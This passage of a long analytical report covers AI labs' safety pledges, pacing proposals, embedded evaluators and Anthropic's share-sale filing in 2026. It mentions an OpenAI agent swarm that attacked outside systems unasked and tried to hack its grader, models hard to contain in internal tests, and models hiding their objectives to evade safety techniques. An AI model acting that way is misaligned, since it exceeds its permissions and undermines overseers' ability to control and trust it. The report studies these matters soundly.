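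Amodei's wider defence was the "race to the top" that Anthropic had long hoped to start, which he said a company can drive far more effectively from the frontier. On this theory, Calvin's first four items are part of the safety strategy because they keep Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic can then present both spending and restraint as signs of care. This makes its motives hard for outsiders to judge, since an ambitious company with no interest in safety would buy the same chips.

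One test of the theory is still whether rivals copy the costly practices, and the record is mixed. Rivals did publish safety frameworks of their own, but by Amodei's account, some have treated Anthropic's strictness on biology as a selling point for themselves. Their response makes the safeguards a convincing signal of Anthropic's priorities, and it is also evidence that the race to the top has not started on biology.

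### Proofs from a model nobody can use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI showed off an unreleased model by posting 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts had proofs that can be checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

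A mathematical proof is nearly ideal evidence of capability. Readers can check it without access to the model or trust in the company, and a laboratory with a weak model cannot produce hundreds of new proofs by spending more on publicity. A proof therefore counts as verifiable information in the game-theoretic sense. Anthropic could not offer similar evidence in April because publishing the flaws that proved its case would have endangered people, so it had to promise proof later. OpenAI's error was visible within a day, which is embarrassing but shows that the checking worked.

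OpenAI gave up little by posting the manuscripts, since it was not selling the model and the proofs did not disclose how it had built it. Posting them showed rivals how far ahead it might be. Investors could see from the proofs that OpenAI's unreleased model was exceptional, whereas Safe Superintelligence had left them unsure whether it had anything exceptional. Researchers choosing an employer could see that OpenAI had a tool they could use only by working there. A correct proof did not show any of these audiences how the model behaves when given a computer and a goal, or what would happen if a malicious customer used it. The manuscripts were evidence only of the model's strength, and a careless laboratory with the same model could have posted them just as easily.

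OpenAI's next display was much harder to check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, it released its record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. One would expect a slowdown from the usual formulas relating loss to model size and data.

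METR could analyse the numbers, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have neither the code nor the unreleased models. A mistaken or selective figure would be far harder to catch than a sign error in a proof. The main protection is that OpenAI will eventually release models, and customers will notice if those models fall short of the curve.

The loss figures can also be read in opposite ways. Someone worried about the speed of AI development could read the post as a warning, because it gave governments and researchers early notice of an acceleration they could not otherwise have seen. An investor could read it as a promise of much better products. A rival would learn that a large improvement was possible, which may be the most useful thing one laboratory can tell another without revealing its methods. The rival would then have reason to hurry. OpenAI served all three audiences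 with the same figures.

By December, labs were routinely showing models they had not released. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with the main result proved in Lean. GeekRadar described the work in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

### Models for internal use only

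Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models internal, and that many no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

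Anonymous employees risk little by talking to a reporter, and outsiders cannot check what they say. But the account came from many people at two competing companies, and it was not obviously in their interest, since many of them presumably own shares in their employers and a model is worth less if the company cannot safely sell it. A cynic could answer that the story also said both companies had models far stronger than anything on the market, which is the same mix of danger and advertising that critics saw in Mythos.

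If a company did keep its best models for itself, the lost sales would be weak evidence of caution. Stix and colleagues pointed out that an ambitious company might give up those sales for faster research. A company that feared its own model would also have to limit its staff's use of the model, particularly to build a successor. Those who wanted training to stop were asking for a much larger sacrifice, since a company that stopped would give up both the sales and the faster research.

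Outsiders would also have trouble finding out that such a model existed. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, the strongest model discussed in the company's latest Risk Report was Opus 4.6. Anthropic decides for itself whether an internal model is risky enough for a report to cover. The public learned about Mythos Preview from a leak, and then from an announcement that Anthropic made because it wanted partners to use the model. A company that kept a model for its own staff would have no such reason to announce it.

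## Calls to slow down while competing, June to December 2026

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic offered to slow or pause its own development if its competitors verifiably did the same. Verification was a problem because a laboratory that can't see which models its rivals use internally has little reason to believe their promises to slow down.

### The June offer

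Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its Anthropic Institute, made the offer to slow down in a blog post about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems could improve themselves without human help. They cited internal data as evidence that current systems were approaching it. They thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good if it gave people time to prepare, and took Cold War arms control as a rough model. If someone built a way to verify such a slowdown, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other developers near the frontier did too.

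In *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*, Gizmodo called this a halfhearted commitment and wondered whether the company had its future shareholders in mind. The wording is cautious. Nobody had built the verification system and no rival had agreed to slow down, so Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. A company that never meant to slow down could have made the same offer if it expected the conditions to stay unmet.

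Clark and Favaro set the conditions because they thought that if only the careful developers slowed, the least cautious would catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. They admitted that verification would be hard, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile siloes". Anthropic said it would spend the following months discussing oversight with policymakers and competitors. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5.

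### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar one might be able to take over the whole internet.

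He called his proposal pacing and distinguished it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

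The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
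3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting outside evaluators watch it, and made slowing down depend on other companies and governments. In Quek's terms, the commitment to evaluators is mostly an installment cost, since the company would keep spending staff time, giving up secrecy and risking embarrassment each time the evaluators published. A careless company has more to hide and would presumably find this harder to accept.

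Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Musk, whose laboratory xAI now belonged to SpaceX, had also signed the 2023 call for a pause and started xAI within months. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's evaluators. He had told his staff earlier that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, and he suggested to *Fortune* that the leading companies were close to a pact. Nobody had written the terms of a joint slowdown, so neither man gave up anything by welcoming one.

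### The listing OpenAI put off

In the same *Fortune* interview, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and was happy to delay.

OpenAI had been leaning towards a 2027 listing since at least June, so its decision to put off a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars may be weaker evidence of caution than it seems. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, traced three successive explanations for much the same date. In June Altman had reportedly refused a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The company also spoke of listing when it was ready, and safety was the last explanation given. Markets were also unsettled, and SpaceX's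 shares had jumped and then fallen sharply after its listing.

With the September statement, OpenAI therefore gave up a 2026 listing that it probably wasn't going to hold anyway. It lost the option of changing its mind late in the year and let Anthropic go to investors first, but it had largely accepted both already. The statement may even have helped OpenAI against Anthropic, since a safety argument against listing that autumn applied equally to a rival preparing to do so.

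Altman's reason could still have been true. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and a company can probably do that more easily before it sells shares to the public. The delay would then preserve OpenAI's freedom to slow down, but it would not show that OpenAI was slowing down.

### A new model to counter GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. A week after the essay, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its own share sale (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

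Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, against about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different companies' models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. These figures cover a few weeks of spending by the customers of two platforms. Anthropic was still the larger business, with annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, while OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Some investors did not think Astra was a serious threat. Others, whom Anthropic was about to ask for money, had begun to doubt that it would keep its lead.

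| Date in 2026 | Calls and promises | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic offers to slow if rivals verifiably do | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing; Altman promises to match the evaluators | |
| 19 September | | Report that Anthropic is weighing a model to counter Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | |
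| 15 October | Anthropic says it has begun to embed METR | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four pilots with evaluators | |
| 3 December | White House publishes deadlines for the accord | |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave it a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equalled a little over four months of progress at that pace. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

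The release did not break any promise. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety before deciding. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have released it sooner without the essay, because Anthropic had published no schedule. Anthropic was also responding to a rival's success when it decided on the timing, and Amodei had blamed that kind of pressure for making the risks worse.

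### Who gains from a joint slowdown

Four days after the essay, Albergotti (2026) offered a commercial interpretation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the largest models might not be the best sales pitch to investors. Reuters found some support for this, reporting that rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when AI companies would become profitable. If every laboratory trained new models more slowly, each could cut one of its largest expenses without losing customers to the others. Companies in most industries would like such an arrangement, but competition law generally forbids it.

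In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on progress tends to suit whoever is ahead when it begins. Anthropic was preparing to go public, had made a profit in two quarters, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary on his own site, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

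The commercial reading has two weaknesses. First, the spending figures show that Anthropic's position in September was less secure than Karpf suggested, and a freeze on the day the essay was published would have left OpenAI with the newest model. Second, investors told Reuters that cheap open-weight models might be a bigger threat to both companies than either was to the other. A slowdown limited to the leading American laboratories would give the developers of those models, many of them Chinese, time to catch up. A limit would be clearly good for business only if it also applied to those developers, and Amodei thought that kind would be the hardest to achieve.

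His defenders answer the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that only a joint slowdown works. If Anthropic had stopped alone in September, its customers could have moved to Astra and the industry would have continued at nearly the same speed. On this view, the company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still release its next model. The argument is sound, but a company that wanted only to save money would also ask for a joint slowdown and keep competing until it got one.

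### When a conditional promise is worth keeping

A simple game shows what the laboratories would need to know about each other. Two laboratories each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives one laboratory's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and neither wants to pause alone. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing pays only if

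4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, p ≥ 2/3.

A laboratory that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race expects a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing. It therefore races, although it would join a pause it trusted.

If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Pausing would be at least as good only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a laboratory certain that its rival would pause does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

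Which number is closer to the truth depends on how much a laboratory gains by getting ahead. Amodei's main reason for slowing is that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI. This suggests a large gain, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Anthropic told investors much the same in 2023, when it predicted that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. A large gain would also make laboratories more tempted to break a pause.

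Announcements don't help much here, because a laboratory wants its rival to pause whatever it plans to do itself. The rival's pause raises the laboratory's payoff from 0 to 4 if it also pauses, and from 2 to at least 3 if it races. If the rival would believe a promise to pause, a laboratory that intends to race gains by making one, so a sensible rival will discount the promise.

Verification changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a laboratory that races secretly, early enough for the other to resume, after which both get 2. A laboratory that pauses now expects 4p + 2d(1 − p), because it sometimes escapes the worst outcome. One that races while its rival pauses gets 3 or 5 only if nobody catches it. Working through the same comparison gives these thresholds for p:

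- 2(1 − d)/(3 − d) if a lone racer gets 3
- 2(1 − d)/(1 + d) if a lone racer gets 5

| Chance of catching a secret racer | Confidence needed if a lone racer gets 3 | Confidence needed if a lone racer gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Impossible |
| One in three | 50% | 100% |
| One in two | 40% | 67% |
| Four in five | 18% | 22% |

If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, a pause that no amount of trust could otherwise support becomes as easy to support as the milder case was without inspectors. If they catch cheats 80% of the time, pausing is reasonable even with a rival one mostly distrusts.

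The real situation is harder because there are more than two laboratories. Suppose a pause fails if any of three rivals breaks it, and the rivals decide independently. A laboratory that needs to be 67% sure that all three will keep to it then has to be about 87% sure of each. Inspectors also have to report a breach before the cheat finishes its next model, or the report comes too late to help the laboratory that waited.

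### What the evaluators were able to publish

Amodei described the evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and in the game above they would supply d. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary testing would not supply it. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. By the time outsiders test a dangerous model, the laboratory may already have used it internally. Many risks also depend on whether the company's own monitors cover every use of the model, which testers cannot learn from the model alone.

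Anthropic acted fairly quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

METR had been working on one assessment since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the arrangement. Until 29 October, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not try them. It learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, information outsiders would need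 to notice a strong model that a company never announces.

Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but different assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

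The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

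An evaluator that Anthropic had given access publicly disagreed with the company in the same month as its record share sale. A laboratory that wanted only flattering reviews would have avoided this, so the disagreement is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's promise meant something.

However, readers could not check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers knew the report was incomplete only because METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depended on it.

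OpenAI's version came later and was narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

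Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme did not meet the pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

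The two companies' records partly fit Amodei's idea of a race to the top. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, matched its promise within a day, and outside researchers were working at both companies by the end of November. But a company doesn't have to do anything to keep such a promise until the evaluators arrive, and by then OpenAI had chosen a less demanding version.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

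Verification could also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and its speed is its ability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. In this model, the danger increases as teams know more about each other's abilities and their own.

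A version with two teams shows why. Suppose the loser gets nothing, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, and each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each settles on a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that adds a little more safety raises its payoff in the half of cases where it wins, but it wins less often, and the two effects exactly cancel.

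If both teams can see both abilities, the trailing team will cut its safety as far as it must to win, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader can stay in front only by keeping its safety no higher than its lead. Two abilities drawn at random from this range differ by 0.2 on average, so average safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but most leads are small, and a team that knows its lead is small cuts safety to protect it.

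METR's assessment gave rivals information of this kind. OpenAI and Google could read that Anthropic was probably improving its models twice as fast as before, and conclude that they had less time than they thought. Anthropic redacted the details, but this hid only how it had done this. OpenAI gave its rivals similar news in November when it published its pretraining loss.

The paper assumes that teams cannot make agreements, but verification is meant to make agreements possible. Its result is a reason for caution about publishing a laboratory's progress while nothing restrains its rivals. Evaluators could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, without releasing the measurements. Rivals would then learn enough to keep pausing, and less that would tempt them to race. The public would have to trust the evaluators even more than METR's readers already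 do.

### The second essay

In November Amodei (2026) proposed putting the plan into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and the last principle was pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

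This partly answered Karpf, who had objected in September to comparing embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors get results because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can't punish anyone, but a law could supply the penalty. Amodei also wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for the harm they cause. This is easier for critics to accept than the override of state law in Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

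A speed limit would face the measurement problem METR had just described. After months of access, the evaluators still could not say with confidence whether the pace had risen by a third or tripled. If a law capped it at double, a company near that limit could argue either way about whether it had complied.

Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In June, Clark and Favaro expected Anthropic to slow or temporarily pause if others verifiably did. The statements are compatible because the June offer depended on a verification system that still does not exist. But anyone who took the offer as a sign that Anthropic wanted a pause would have found less support for that view in November.

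Amodei repeated that a company can best drive the race to the top by leading the field, and added that recruits help by telling the employers they rejected what had attracted them to Anthropic. He conceded that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was therefore drawing others into both the race to the top and the race on capabilities. He thought this was a bad trade-off if the safety standard at the top was still far too low, especially as Amodei admitted that a company in second place could have some of the same influence.

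### The White House accord and its deadlines

The companies' only joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September. It did not commit anyone to slow down. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

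Signing the accord told outsiders very little about a company, because laboratories that had argued for years over how careful to be all signed the same text. The accord may also have weakened a stronger promise that Altman had made, because OpenAI could now describe its pilots as compliance with the accord, a respectable but lower standard.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the companies, the White House published some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

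| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for those safeguards into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

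Journalists will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by December 31, but will find it harder to learn what the auditor may see or whether it can publish its findings, as METR could. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditor had reported on a model.

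## What Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing, October 2026

On 26 October, four weeks after signing the White House accord, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic could be sued over the filing's statements about its releases, whereas the accord has no penalty for companies that miss a deadline.

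Outsiders saw Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors only because it leaked. Recruits and rivals could read the S-1 the same day investors did, so the company had less room to promise ambition to one audience and restraint to another.

### What the law punishes

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would care about. They can also sue if it left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once a buyer shows that a statement was false, the company has almost no defence, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by proving that they checked with reasonable care. A private company takes much less legal risk when it writes a blog post about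 pausing.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged its accuracy.

Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing safety claims. Judges usually assume that no sensible investor relies on general self-praise, such as a claim to be committed to responsible AI, so a company takes little legal risk by including it even in an S-1. Buyers can recover at most the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They would have to fall by more than a quarter from that level before an investor who bought at $83 had a loss to sue over. If Anthropic skipped a safety test and nothing went wrong, it would owe its shareholders nothing, even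 if it had put other people in danger.

The risk factors are the part of an S-1 where a company lists what could go wrong. If it warned specifically about an event, it has a good defense when the event happens and shareholders sue. Anthropic had more reason than most to warn at length, because a 1995 law that shields the forecasts of listed companies does not cover a first sale of shares. Readers therefore can't learn much from broad warnings about how worried the managers are. A warning can also mislead if the event has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when, they alleged, it already had.

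### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that when a seller may stay silent but cannot lie, a sceptical buyer will get the seller to reveal nearly everything. Grossman's paper was about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom's was about good and bad news more generally.

Suppose each laboratory has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it protects its model weights, with every score equally likely. The laboratory knows its score and can publish proof of it. If every laboratory kept quiet, investors would assume the average, 50, so any laboratory scoring above 50 would gain by publishing. Investors would then conclude that the silent ones averaged 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst laboratory has nothing to gain by publishing, so investors are right to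 assume that a silent laboratory has the lowest score.

Companies often stay silent, so something must stop this process. Publishing may do harm, for example by giving a thief useful details. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points. A laboratory that scores 40 then ends up with 20 whether it publishes or joins the silent group, whose average is 20, so every laboratory below 40 stays silent. Silence is also safer when the company itself may not know the answer, a case the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If half of all laboratories have never measured their security, and publishing does no harm, any laboratory that scores below about 41 can stay silent and pass for one of them.

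Both obstacles apply to AI laboratories. Anthropic gave the first as its reason for redacting the evaluator METR's evidence. The second applies because investors would most like to know whether the managers would hold back a finished model for a long time at great expense, and the managers may not know that themselves.

The theory also requires that readers can trust what the company does disclose, and some parts of the S-1 are easier to trust than others. Anyone can read the proposed charter and the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because Anthropic filed both as exhibits. Anthropic can be held liable for misstating its financial figures, though accountants had not audited the 2026 figures. Statements about past conduct are harder for outsiders to confirm, but shareholders who sued could demand the internal records. Nobody can check statements about Anthropic's future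 decisions.

### What the filing commits Anthropic to do before a release

In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, reports that the company's S-1 describes a check before each model release. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic decides on development and deployment case by case, and its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the process.

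Most of these statements describe only what the company "may" do, so it could release every model on schedule without making them false. But if Anthropic told investors that its red team reviews each model before release and then launched one without a review, it would have made a false statement about its own practice. The S-1 therefore commits the company to reviewing models much more firmly than to any particular outcome of a review.

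Anthropic also told investors in the S-1 that it had postponed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). At the pace Epoch AI measured, a month of progress is a little over one point on its index, on which Anthropic led GPT-6 Astra by five points in November. So the delay was a real sacrifice, and the company could be sued if it had made it up. But a laboratory that cared only about money would also protect its most valuable property from theft, so the delay is better evidence of discipline than of concern for the public.

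Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. He also found that the business plan centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Rivals will have noticed that claim. In the earlier game of pausing and racing, two laboratories could sustain a joint pause on trust if racing while the other paused earned a laboratory 3, but not if it earned 5. A company that tells its shareholders it must close the loop or lose is in effect telling other laboratories that the payoff is 5. They have more reason to believe this statement than one in an essay, because it carries legal risk.

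### The warnings, and the dispute behind one of them

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Along with the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said some people inside the company shared this concern. It warned that models might take harmful actions on their own and at scale. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

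Two of the warnings are specific enough to be informative. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also said that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A lawyer adding routine warnings would hardly need to include the warning about measurement, and a company that wanted only to advertise its models' power would leave it out.

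Mowshowitz thought the S-1 still understated the danger. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and played down its own willingness to pay for safety. He and Nolan can both be right, because he is comparing the S-1 with Amodei's essays and Nolan is comparing it with other companies' filings. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which would be hard to reconcile with the tone of a share sale.

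Anthropic also warned investors about political conflicts that had already occurred. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The company sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

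Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might put off buying, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan lists possible nationalisation as a second political risk, alongside the dispute.

Few of the safety positions described so far have faced an opponent that could punish the company so directly. Anthropic still held this one eight months later, with a share sale approaching and one court having ruled against it, which is better evidence of whether its positions survive pressure than most of its promises are. But the position concerns what customers may do with a model, so it is little guide to whether Anthropic would delay one. The warning may also weaken the race to the top, because any laboratory considering the same stand can now read, in a document written under threat of liability,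 what harm Anthropic expects from it.

### The amended filing and the sale

Anthropic amended the S-1 on 2 November to add its third-quarter results, and also added a sentence on the speed of its research. The first version came out while METR was still gathering evidence inside the company. In the new text, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The policy sets that threshold at two years' progress in one year, and crossing it brings extra duties.

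The amendment gave the public a more urgent account than the Risk Report had in August. The prospect of liability was probably part of the reason, since investors who learned of the crossing weeks after buying could have argued that the company had hidden it. The Facebook case shows that Anthropic would still be in danger if it had in fact crossed the line by November, because "may imminently" would then present a past event as a future possibility.

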